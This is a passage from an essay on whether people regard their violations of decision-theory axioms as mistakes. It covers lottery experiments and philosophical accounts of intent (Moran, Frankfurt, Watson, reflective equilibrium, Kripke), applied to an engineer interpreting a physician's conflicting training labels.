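| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 44% |
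| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 20% |

(In the remaining few per cent, subjects changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the axiom.)

Subjects who reconciled their rule and choices usually changed the choices, as Savage did. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that the original choices in those cases were mistakes, because people saw strictly more information when they revised them. They add that this doesn't make violations mistakes in general.

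The totals depend heavily on which questions the subjects got. Four questions tested stochastic dominance and only one tested branch independence, so dominance accounted for 41% of the violations. If each axiom were weighted equally, subjects would have changed their choices in 57% of violations and dropped the axiom in only 7%.

Some subjects may follow a rule just because they are given it. A person who changes her choices to fit a rule that favours worse lotteries has either misunderstood it or deferred to it, and the same must be true of some people who changed their choices to fit the real axioms. Some subjects had endorsed both an axiom and its opposite, so the same people faced both kinds of conflict. They changed their choices in 40% of their violations of the axioms and 19% of their violations of the opposites. So they cared which rule they were following, but sometimes deferred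 to a bad one.

People who leave a conflict unresolved may not have thought it through. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that rise could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they endorsed more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, which looks like fatigue. A physician asked to review dozens of conflicts might also leave some unresolved because she is tired.

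### Which axioms people revise towards

Many other researchers have taken this experiment to show that people regard their violations as mistakes. Bayle and colleagues examined 86 papers that cite it and found that 55 used it as evidence or motivation for that view. They then reanalysed the data. For each subject and axiom, they calculated the share of violations that the subject had fixed by changing her choices, so that a person with many violations counted no more than a person with one.

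Across all the axioms together, people still revised more towards the axioms than towards the opposites. Taken separately, the difference held up for only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. (It also held for branch independence under the original method of analysis.)

This does not show that people stand by their violations of the other four. For consistency, the comparison included only seven violations of its opposite, too few to detect much, and Bayle and colleagues call for a larger sample. When subjects had given two different answers to the same question, they changed one to match the other in 79% of cases, so they probably regarded the inconsistency as a mistake.

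The evidence on independence is stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on that axiom with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule they had endorsed in 31% of violations, whether that rule was independence (471 violations) or its opposite (216 violations). They also dropped the two rules at nearly the same rate, 24% for independence and 22% for its opposite. The appeal of independence therefore doesn't seem to be what led them to revise.

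Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who break independence are rejecting it, as Slovic and Tversky thought. But people who reject a rule should drop it when they have the chance, and three-quarters of the time these people didn't. A better explanation, which Bayle and colleagues also discuss, is that subjects may not have understood how their choices broke the rules, even with the explanation on the screen, because independence, branch independence and dominance all involve mixtures of lotteries. If so, their verdicts aren't evidence that they made a mistake or that they rejected a rule.

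Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that subjects who did well on puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer were less inclined to side with the independence axiom. Those with above-average scores dropped the axiom about as often as they changed their choices (30% against 27%), while those with below-average scores changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%). This does not support the view that choices violating the axiom are mistakes, since one might have expected more reflective people to correct more of their errors. These are only correlations, though, and low scorers may have had more errors to correct.

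One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they "ended up switching them all back to what the rule would pick for me." This person apparently used the rule to settle choices they had never felt sure about, so the switch is weak evidence that they had preferred the rule's option all along.

Bayle and colleagues tested whether the more robust result would replicate in a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. It did, but the effect was much smaller. On average, people who had endorsed the axiom and broken it changed their choices to fix 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory study, the figures by the same measure were about 71% and 17%.

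At least 29% of participants must have endorsed both the axiom and its opposite, since 78% endorsed the first and 51% the second. Nobody can want both a rule that keeps her choice when an option disappears and a rule that reverses it, so many of these participants must have misunderstood what they were endorsing or paid little attention. A physician who writes "accuracy counts for 60%" on a form could be just as careless, and the engineer would then learn very little from a later conflict between that number and her choices.

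### Slips and deliberate violations

Perhaps people have a reason to break some axioms. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) looked for lotteries that would give people a reason to do so. In the example below, a random number from 1 to 100 decides the prize.

| | Numbers 1–18 | Numbers 19–38 | Numbers 39–80 | Numbers 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
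| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of winning at least €9 and Lottery 2 only 58%. Stochastic dominance therefore favours Lottery 1. But if the number drawn is above 80, a person who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. She might accept slightly worse odds to avoid that regret. When Graham Loomes and colleagues gave 90 subjects a version of this choice in 1992, 42% took the dominated lottery.

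Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn, mostly students, leaving out independence and irrelevant alternatives. Under their version of consistency, subjects had to give the same answer to the same question and also treat two lotteries alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes, even when different numbers won those prizes. They included no opposites of the axioms or meaningless rules, and called the axioms "choice assistants" rather than rules. At the end, every subject could revise every decision, whether or not they had endorsed or broken an axiom.

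Subjects endorsed the axioms less often than in Ohio, and the rates varied more, from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. Once again, endorsing an axiom did not predict whether they followed it. Subjects broke an axiom at least once in 41% of the cases where they had endorsed it and 39% of the cases where they hadn't.

The researchers then classified each subject's response to each axiom. They called a violation a mistake if the subject changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it. They called it intentional if she kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. Such a violation would count as rational by the economist Itzhak Gilboa's subjective standard. Subjects did not violate the axiom in 59% of cases, and their behaviour was too mixed to interpret in another 16%. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes.

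This figure describes a different group of people from the Ohio figure, which it appears to reverse. Herweg and colleagues count a subject as an intentional violator if she never endorsed branch independence, broke it, and then changed nothing. Her choice doesn't conflict with her own rule, as the physician's does, because she never adopted the rule. By the researchers' own figures, subjects had changed their minds about the axiom in only 29% of the intentional violations, and in the rest they had declined it from the start.

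Declining an axiom may not mean rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand her choices over to it. Some people also prefer to choose for themselves.

A curator has written her rule down, so she is better compared with subjects who endorsed the axiom first. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at those subjects, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, to 13% for dominance, about 44% for transitivity and for consistency, and 63% for branch independence. The researchers could be confident about which kind of violation was more common only for dominance, where most violations were mistakes even though the lotteries gave people a reason to break the axiom.

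### Showing people two choices and no rule

A researcher can also show people that two of their choices conflict without showing them the axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions described the same investments in different ways. For example, one question presented a risk in two stages, and another gave the overall chances of each outcome.

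If a student chose the safer investment under one description and the riskier one under the other, the researchers showed her both answers on one screen. They asked whether it made sense to answer the two questions the same way or differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither. They did the same when a student's choices formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and invited her to rank the options or decline to.

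The researchers kept the material simple, since people can hardly judge an axiom they don't understand. All the probabilities were 25% or 50%, and students had some basic training in probability first. They also broke independence into six smaller axioms that are easier to grasp.

The researchers invited students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure. Across both sessions, these students revised their original choices 46.0% of the time when the choices were inconsistent. About half the time, the researchers also offered them the chance to revise choices that already agreed, and they accepted only 1.9% of these offers. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

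The 1.9% shows that students did not change answers merely because someone offered them the chance. They may still have changed the inconsistent ones to avoid looking inconsistent in front of a researcher, rather than because they saw an error. The 1.9% can't rule this out, because students had nothing to be embarrassed about when their answers already agreed.

Inconsistencies with one axiom did not decline at all. Under that axiom, roughly, outcomes that might have happened but didn't should not affect a choice. Benjamin and colleagues treat it as an exception to their conclusion that most of the violations were mistakes. The exception is consistent with the German lotteries, which also invited people to compare what they got with what they could have had. In both experiments, some people seem to have cared about that comparison even after they saw the conflict it caused.

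This kind of confrontation makes choices more consistent without showing anyone a rule. In a standard model of risk preferences that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the choices, the variance of the random error fell by 70% after the confrontation. They found no systematic shift towards safer or riskier investments, although their estimates were noisy. An engineer could similarly show the physician that she picked the longer answer in one case and the shorter answer in a nearly identical one, and let her resolve the inconsistency before he mentions her weights.

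### How the design can move the verdict

The results of these experiments differ partly because the subjects answered different questions. The table compares the three experiments in which subjects received no explicit arguments for or against an axiom.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues | Benjamin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the subject saw | A rule she had endorsed and the choices that broke it | A rule, endorsed or not, and all her choices that tested it | Her own choices, without a rule |
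| Unappealing rules | Six opposites and six meaningless rules | None | None |
| Who could revise | People who had endorsed the rule and broken it | Everyone | People with inconsistent choices, and some with consistent ones |
| How violations appeared | One at a time | All those of one axiom together | One conflict at a time |
| The choices | Lotteries known to produce violations | Lotteries that give a reason for a violation | Retirement investments with simple odds |
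| Commonest way of resolving a conflict | Change the choice | Reject the axiom | Make the choices agree |

The opposites and meaningless rules may have made the real axioms look better than they would have alone. On the four axioms that both studies used, endorsement ranged from 82% to 90% in Ohio and from 40% to 83% in Bonn. A subject who has just rejected a rule that picks the worse lottery may more readily accept the next sensible one. But the opposites also showed that people sometimes change their choices to fit an absurd rule. An engineer can still include absurd rules as a check, much like a sham conflict, and avoid the contrast by having the physician state her own criteria before she sees any bad ones.

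Humphrey and Kruse object that offering revisions only to people who endorsed an axiom excludes those most likely to reject it. In an earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) checked how much this matters by applying their own classification to the Ohio data for the four axioms the studies share. Even if every violation by a non-endorser counted as intentional, about two-thirds of the interpretable violations would still be mistakes.

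Herweg and colleagues also showed a further 112 people in Bonn the lotteries in the plain format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, which lists each lottery's prizes and chances separately and does not show what the other lottery would have paid. They then counted only people who had endorsed an axiom and broken it. These people dropped the axiom in 36% of 95 violations, changed their choices in 11%, and changed neither in 52%. None of the 95 violations concerned dominance. On the other three axioms, subjects in Ohio changed their choices in about 70% of violations and dropped the axiom in about 2%. So neither the selection of people nor the display explains most of the disagreement.

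The display affected whether people broke dominance. When numbers and prizes were laid out so that people could see what they might miss, 52% of subjects broke dominance at least once. In the plain format nobody did, because the better lottery was obvious. For the other three axioms, changing the display had little effect on the proportion of violations that were intentional rather than mistakes.

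The lotteries probably matter more. Herweg and colleagues give an example from the Ohio study. One lottery paid $2 with a 10% chance, $16 with a 5% chance and $19 with an 85% chance. The other paid $2 with a 5% chance, $3 with a 5% chance and $19 with a 90% chance. The second is better, but anyone comparing them line by line will notice $16 against $3 and may choose the first. People who make this mistake have no reason to defend their choice once they understand it. In the Bonn lotteries, people had a reason for their choice that still held after they understood the conflict. Each study may well be right about the violations it collected, but neither shows how often violations in general are mistakes.

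An engineer can likewise influence the physician's verdicts by choosing which pairs to show her. She will mostly side with her rule if he selects pairs in which the long answer contains a glaring error, and with her picks if the long answer adds useful warnings. He should not report either result as the rate at which her picks are mistakes.

Showing violations together rather than singly could also change how people interpret them. A single violation looks like a slip and is easy to correct, but several in a row may suggest to a person that she doesn't want the rule, which is why Herweg and colleagues showed all the choices about an axiom at once. If the physician sees only A and B, she may say she was tired, but after seeing twenty pairs in which she took the longer answer, she may start to wonder what the longer answers had that she wanted. Nobody has tested the effect of showing violations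 together by itself, though, and the Bonn study also changed the wording, the language and the lotteries.

People may leave a conflict alone partly because revising an answer takes effort. In the Ohio laboratory, a subject's earlier decisions stayed in place unless she changed them, and in Bonn subjects had to click a "Make Changes" button before they could revise anything. The online version of the Ohio study instead required people to say whether they wanted to keep the rule and whether they wanted to keep their choices. They still left 40% of their violations of independence in place, compared with 47% in the laboratory, so avoiding effort can't be the whole explanation.

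Finally, showing people that they broke a rule can act as an argument for the rule, even when nobody argues for it. According to Herweg and colleagues, Benjamin and colleagues objected to the Ohio study on the grounds that a plausible rule may serve as an argument for itself, while the subject sees no argument for breaking it. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply in effect that their subjects had chosen the rule, so the advice was their own. People seem readier to defy the axiom when they read arguments on both sides. In a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, as Herweg and colleagues summarize it, people systematically broke Savage's principle after reading the arguments, but not before. An engineer who shows the physician her weights beside her pick of B has presented the case for her rule. To present the case for her pick as well, he would have to show her what B contains that A leaves out.

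## Whether the expert's verdict reports an intent or creates one

Suppose the physician picked answer B over answer A in January. In March the engineer gives her both answers in full, reminds her that she picked B, and shows her that the weights she wrote down favour A. He also points out what B contains that A leaves out. She rereads everything and says she should have picked A.

Most engineers would record A as her intent. There is a good argument for trusting her, but it doesn't show that she intended A in January.

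### The argument for taking her word

The argument runs as follows:

1. When the physician gives her verdict, she sees both her rule and her choice. When she wrote the rule and when she made the choice, she had only one of them in view.
2. A judgement that someone makes with more information has more authority than one she made with less.
3. Nobody else has better standing to say what she wants the system to do.
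4. Therefore, her verdict is her intent.

Whether she sees more in March depends on what the engineer shows her. In January she read two medical answers in full. If she now sees only their scores for accuracy, clarity and length, she knows more about her rule than she did then, but less about the answers. Even a full display can't show her what caused her to pick B, and it won't show which of her other picks her verdict would overturn unless the engineer recalculates them.

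More information usually improves a judgement, but not always. If the engineer tells the doctor that the other doctors on the project picked A, that may well sway her, though it is weak evidence of what this patient needs. The order in which she learns things may also affect her verdict. Suppose she would choose A if she reread A first, and B if she reread B first. She would have the same information either way, so the two verdicts would have equal authority, but they can't both be her intent.

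The extra information may make her a better judge in March of which answer a patient should receive, but that would not by itself make her a more reliable source on what she wanted in January.

The premise about standing is the strongest of the three, but it doesn't cover the case where a hospital hired the physician to apply its own guideline. There the hospital decides how much length should count, and her verdict is only advice. Still, an outsider has weak grounds for overruling her about what she herself wants. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes experiments on how people judge someone who rejects one of her own desires. People tend to think the desire is part of her true self if it is a desire to do something good, but not if it is a desire to do something bad. An engineer who likes short answers may therefore dismiss the physician's taste for length as a bias, while one who likes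 thorough answers may see it as her real view.

The physician may be the best-placed person to report what she intended, but she can still be wrong. And if she had no settled view in January, there is no earlier intent for her to report. The premises give the engineer a good reason to act on her verdict, but the conclusion that her verdict *is* her intent could mean at least three things.

### Detecting, deciding and replacing

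Like Savage's switch to Gamble 3, the physician's verdict might reveal what she wanted all along or replace one intent with another. It might also settle something she had never decided. All three readings give the engineer the same label for A and B from now on, but they differ about the labels the physician gave before.

| | Detecting | Deciding | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wanted in January | A | Nothing settled | B |
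| Her pick of B | A mistake | Neither right nor wrong | Correct at the time |
| The old label | Change it, and suspect similar picks | Withdraw it, and ask her about similar pairs | Keep it as a record of her earlier view, but don't train a new system on it |
| How the verdict can go wrong | She misjudges what she wanted | She decides carelessly, or doesn't stick to her decision | She changes her mind for a bad reason |

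These differences affect how many of the expert's labels count as errors. Suppose 600 of her 5,000 picks break her stated rule. She reviews a random 50 of these and sides with the rule on 40. If her verdicts reflect what she wanted all along, about 480 of her original labels are wrong, an error rate of nearly 10%, and the engineer should wonder how carefully she labelled the rest. If she has changed her mind, she may have made no errors. If she had never made up her mind, the 480 labels recorded passing inclinations, and counting them as errors would make her seem careless about a question nobody had asked her to settle.

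To tell these apart, the engineer should look for evidence from before the confrontation. If the physician chose the shorter answer in similar pairs whenever she was fresh, she probably preferred A all along. If she chose the longer one every time and wrote in her notes that patients need thorough answers, she probably changed her mind in March. If she gave different answers when shown the same pair twice, she may never have had a view. Her recollection in March is weaker evidence, because people often misreport the reasons for their choices.

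A mixture is quite possible, with some verdicts correcting slips and others settling questions that she had never considered.

### Making up her mind

The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a person is the agent of her own mental life rather than a spectator of it. On this view, she can answer a question about what she wants by deciding. This may seem odd, because we usually treat such questions as factual and assume that she answers them by looking inward.

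Moran builds on an example from Gareth Evans. If you ask someone whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about armies and alliances rather than searching her mind for the belief. When she concludes that there will be a war, she has made up her mind, which is how she knows what she believes. Moran extends the point to intentions and other attitudes that people hold for reasons.

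The physician can likewise answer the engineer in two ways. She can look at her fitted weights and say, "I seem to favour long answers." Moran calls this *attribution*, and the statistician could say the same about her with equal authority. Or she can think about patients and say, "A patient with these symptoms should get the longer answer." This is *avowal*, a commitment that only she can make.

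Moran's account explains how a physician's verdict can have authority even if she is very bad at explaining her past choices. But that authority covers only what she now thinks. If she adds that she picked B because she was tired, she is making a claim about causes, which the engineer can check against the time of day she made the choice.

A commitment can also fail. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. At the gaming table, he finds that yesterday's resolution won't restrain him unless he renews it. He could treat the resolution as a fact about himself and predict his behaviour from it, but then he would also have to count the resolutions he has broken as evidence. Similarly, the physician may say in March that length will count for 10% from now on, while the statistician predicts that it will count for 30%. Their statements are compatible because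 hers is a commitment and his is a forecast. If his forecast comes true, the engineer has to decide whether she is failing to keep her commitment or has quietly dropped it.

Some attitudes don't respond to deliberation at all. A patient in therapy may accept her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed, but see nothing in what happened to justify the feeling. She can then attribute the feeling to herself without being able to avow it. Critics have also accused Moran of overintellectualizing the mind. In *Replies to Critics* (Moran, 2007), he denies that his picture of deliberation is intellectualist in any objectionable sense.

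Whether or not that charge is fair to Moran, it raises a real worry about confrontations. A physician with twenty years' experience may notice that an answer would frighten a patient long before she can say why. If she decides by reviewing the reasons she can state, she will tend to favor whatever is easiest to put into words, which is usually her written rule.

### A desire about her desires

The physician's pick expressed an inclination towards B. Perhaps her verdict has authority because it is about whether she wants that inclination to influence the system.

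Harry Frankfurt made this kind of attitude central to his account of what a person is. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) distinguishes a *first-order desire*, a desire to do something, from a *second-order desire*, a desire to have or not to have some desire. When someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

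Frankfurt illustrates the idea with drug addicts. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own", and when he gives in he can sensibly say that the craving moved him against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has the same cravings but doesn't care which desire he acts on. A third is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

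The physician who disowns her taste for length resembles the unwilling addict. If she instead looked at the 45% and said it was exactly what she wanted, she would resemble the willing addict. Her picks would be the same, but the engineer would now have her endorsement of them.

Frankfurt allows that people can be ambivalent or deceive themselves about their second-order desires, and that they can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. So even on his view, a physician's verdict may express their own stance and still be a bad one.

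Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order volition should count as what the physician herself wants, since it is itself only a desire. If she has a desire for long answers and another to be rid of it, the second has merely "increase[d] the number of contenders". She might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Suppose she wants to stop favouring long answers only because she fears her colleagues will think her easily impressed. She may not want that fear to govern her either. That would be a third-order desire, which raises the same question.

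Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary, because declaring an end to the questions doesn't explain why they should end there.

Frankfurt's reply in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988) relies on a comparison with arithmetic, as Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016). Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the sum forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop when her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none. Her decision then makes the desire fully her own.

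The comparison with adding up a sum gives the physician a sensible rule for when to stop checking. But rechecking a sum is useful because the sum already has a correct answer, which repeated checks tend to reach. If the physician's decision is what makes a desire her own, her checks have no earlier answer to reach. Agreement among them shows that her view is stable, but a biased view can also be stable.

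In 1992 Frankfurt proposed instead that a person identifies with a desire when she is *satisfied* with it, meaning that she has no tendency to change her condition. This stops the regress because she needs no further attitude. Peeters reports David Velleman's objection that a depressed person may also have no inclination to change anything. The same may be true of a physician who has reviewed forty conflicts in an afternoon. The subjects in Ohio who had to pay to choose for themselves left many more conflicts alone at the end of the session than at the start, though they probably weren't satisfied.

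Velleman also doubts that people should disown their desires so readily. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the man became ill from trying to disown the hatred, not from having mixed feelings. A curator who disowns a preference for length risks nothing so serious, but if the preference was partly a concern for completeness, she may disown that concern along with the taste for padding.

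Frankfurt's later work leaves less to the person's decision. In a Stanford lecture published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), he still describes deciding as making up one's mind, and holds that accepting an attitude changes its status. But he argues that a person has to know what she *does* care about, which is a question of fact, before she can work out what she *should* care about. She can't always change what she cares about by deciding to, because "our will is not invariably subject to our will".

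This seems right about the physician. She can decide that length deserves 10%, but she probably can't decide to stop caring whether a patient with chest pain goes to hospital. If a weight of 10% produces a system that leaves out the warning signs, she will be unhappy with it, and her unhappiness will be evidence of what she cared about before she gave her verdict. Frankfurt also holds that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to see it as a lapse if the desire fades. A month later, the engineer could therefore show her some choices in which she broke the rule she chose. If she calls them lapses rather than shrugging them off, she probably cares about the rule.

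Watson instead gives authority to what the person values, which is roughly the principles and ends that she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making for a good and defensible life. He gives two reasons not to assume that the physician's written rule states her values and her picks merely reveal her appetites. If she were never inclined to act on a supposed value, her conduct would show that she didn't hold it. And people can absorb attitudes from their upbringing that they don't endorse on reflection, such as an aversion to divorce that persists in someone who sees no justification for staying married. The physician might similarly have learned to recite "Accuracy comes first" at medical school without endorsing it.

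Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order of the questions wrong, because people deciding what to do generally ask first which action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. The engineer should therefore ask the physician "Which of these answers should the patient get?" rather than "Do you want to be influenced by length?", which invites her to defend her character.

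Neither Frankfurt nor Watson says much about where the higher attitude came from. Watson raised the problem in his 1982 introduction. The contented citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that govern their behaviour perfectly, but someone else put them there. He admits that this worry applies to his own theory as well as Frankfurt's. A curator who adopts a rule because the display made any other answer look foolish has a milder form of the same problem.

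### Balancing rules against cases

So far the physician has given a single verdict. Philosophers who write about reflective equilibrium imagine her going back and forth many times.

Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We amend a rule if it allows an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to morality. He started from *considered judgements*, leaving out those that people make hesitantly, when they are upset, or when they stand to gain. A pick the physician made at the end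 of a long session would not qualify.

She might keep accuracy and clarity at two to one and adjust only the weight on length. Her verdict for A over B requires that weight to be below about 28%. The engineer might then show her E and F, where her written rule only narrowly favours E. If she reads them and is sure that the patient should get F, the weight must also be above about 12%. Any weight between about 12% and 28% would agree with both of her considered judgements.

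At the end, the expert has a rule and a set of judgements that support each other. She may be right to act on them whether or not she held them in January, but it would be strange to insist that she had intended, say, 20% all along.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can reach this kind of equilibrium on a plainly bad rule. Many gamblers believe that after a long run of red, black becomes more likely. On reflection, they accept both the general principle and the particular inferences they draw from it. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that endorsed the principle. If equilibrium were enough to justify a rule, these gamblers would be justified in believing theirs, but they aren't.

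A curator could do the same. Suppose the physician writes "longer answers are safer" and always picks the longer answer. An engineer who looks only for conflicts between her rule and her picks will find none, and so will have no reason to question her.

One reply is to require what Rawls and Norman Daniels call a *wide* equilibrium. A *narrow* equilibrium is only between a person's rules and her judgements, while a wide one also requires her to consider rival rules, the arguments for them, and her background beliefs. The gambler presumably believes that past spins of a roulette wheel don't affect the next one, and to reach a wide equilibrium he would have to consider what that belief implies. This helps with most gamblers, but a stubborn one could give up the belief instead.

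Stich and Nisbett's own remedy was to look to the equilibrium of the people we regard as authorities on reasoning, rather than the gambler's. That remedy is awkward here because the curator is already the authority, and the logic textbook's author presumably was too. L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary reasoners in 1981, arguing that errors like the gambler's are failures to apply a sound underlying competence, and that our standards for calling them errors themselves rest on ordinary people's intuitions. His reply is least convincing when a person has thought the matter over and still endorses the error.

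The objection is weaker against a theory of intent than against a theory of justification. The gambler intends to bet on black even though his principle is false. Likewise, the physician may want a system that favours long answers, however bad the idea is.

But people usually want one thing for the sake of another. Frankfurt observes that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. If the physician wants long answers only to help patients understand, and long answers don't help, then the equilibrium she reaches between her rule and her picks is mistaken by her own standard, and comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

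### Gilboa's test

Itzhak Gilboa approaches these conflicts by asking whether the person would regret her choice, not what she intended. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* (2001), he and David Schmeidler propose that a choice is rational for a person if she doesn't regret it after someone analyzes it for her without giving her new information, and irrational for her if she would want to change it.

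Under this test, whether a choice is rational depends on who makes it. Savage's choice of Gamble 4 was irrational for him because he changed it when he saw the lottery table. The same choice may have been rational for Allais, who understood the axiom well and still defended such choices. The physician's choice of B was irrational for her if she regrets it after seeing how it conflicts with her weights.

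The condition about new information affects the order in which the engineer should present evidence to the physician. If he shows her her weights together with a trial on what patients understand, and she then abandons B, he can't tell whether she had been irrational or merely uninformed. He should show her the weights first, record her verdict, and only then show her the trial.

The test has two weaknesses. A person who doesn't understand the analysis will feel no regret and so will pass. The result can also depend on which analysis she sees. The physician may regret picking B when she is shown her weights, but if she had picked A, she might have regretted that as soon as someone listed the warning signs A leaves out. Both choices would then count as irrational for her, and the test wouldn't help her decide between them.

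Gilboa and several colleagues later distinguished two standards of rationality. A choice is *objectively* rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Many of the physician's picks probably meet only the subjective standard, and on a close pair, either answer might meet it. An engineer can reasonably build on a verdict that withstands such criticism. But a preference the physician formed yesterday may withstand it as well as one she has held for years, so the engineer can't use this test to determine whether she has detected an intent, decided on one or replaced one.

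### When there was nothing to report

In the physician's equilibrium, length gets somewhere between 12% and 28% of the weight. The engineer now shows her another pair, G and H. G is one point more accurate and one point clearer, and H is four points longer. G wins if length gets less than 20% of the weight and H wins if it gets more, so everything she has said so far is consistent with either result.

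More picks would narrow the range, but they could never rule out every alternative. If no answer in the training set is longer than 600 words, her picks fit the rule "longer is better" and the rule "longer is better up to 600 words, and worse after that" equally well. Or suppose that answers differ in just ten features, each present or absent. There are then 1,024 kinds of answer and 523,776 possible pairs, and a training set of 5,000 pairs would cover less than 1% of them. If her preferences are transitive, her picks will settle some of the other pairs, but many will remain undecided.

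She could try to close the gaps by stating her rule more fully, but someone still has to interpret what she writes. For example, "accurate" may or may not cover an answer that contains only true sentences but omits a rare side effect. If she adds a sentence about omissions, someone will have to decide what counts as rare. Ludwig Wittgenstein made the general point that if every rule needed another rule to interpret it, nobody could follow one.

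In 1982, Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a puzzle about someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they fit equally well a function Kripke calls "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition by "plus", as we assume she did. It can't be her past sums, because they fit both functions. It can't simply be what she *would* answer, because she would get some large sums wrong, and nobody thinks her mistakes are part of what she means by "plus".

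The last point also rules out defining the physician's intent as whatever she would pick if an engineer showed her every possible pair. She would be tired or careless on some of those pairs, and he wanted to know her intent so that he could correct such picks. If he counts only the picks she would make under good conditions, he has to say which conditions are good, and her verdict on A and B may depend on which ones he chooses.

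Kripke's puzzle applies to all meaning, so it gives no special reason to distrust curators. Whatever its solution, the physician did not mean "typeface" when she wrote "accuracy". But a more modest indeterminacy is enough to cause a problem here. Watson says that a person's evaluative standpoint need not be completely determinate, and that there may be "things about which one simply does not know what to do or say". The physician may have had a definite view about A and B but none about G and H.

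If she now says that the patient should get H, she has extended her rule to a case it did not cover. The engineer can use her answer as a label for H and raise the lower limit on the weight for length to 20%. But he shouldn't mark her January picks as mistakes just because a weight above 20% would have decided them differently, since she had not yet ruled out 15% when she made them.

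## Whether the verdict is as unreliable as other self-reports

The engineer went back to the physician because she seemed to have described her own judgement badly. Now she says that she should have picked A, and he changes the label. A sceptic may fairly ask why he believes her this time:

1. The physician's account of her own judgement proved unreliable, which is why the engineer confronted her.
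2. Her verdict is another account of her own judgement.
3. So her verdict has no better claim to belief than her rule had.

Asking whether she is sure doesn't help, because her answer would be a third account of the same kind. (Watson's regress concerned which of a person's desires has authority. This one concerns evidence, and it arises even if everyone agrees that the decision is hers.)

The first step is weaker than it sounds, since a poor model can produce a gap between her stated weights and the model's. Even if her report about length was wrong, the conclusion assumes, without saying so, that she uses the same faculty to state her weights as to give a verdict. If she uses different ones, her mistake about the weights may be no evidence about her verdict. For example, a cook who can't say how much salt she uses can often taste that a soup needs more.

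### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

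In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind for categories such as detergents. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

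People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, and the scene affected them just as much. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

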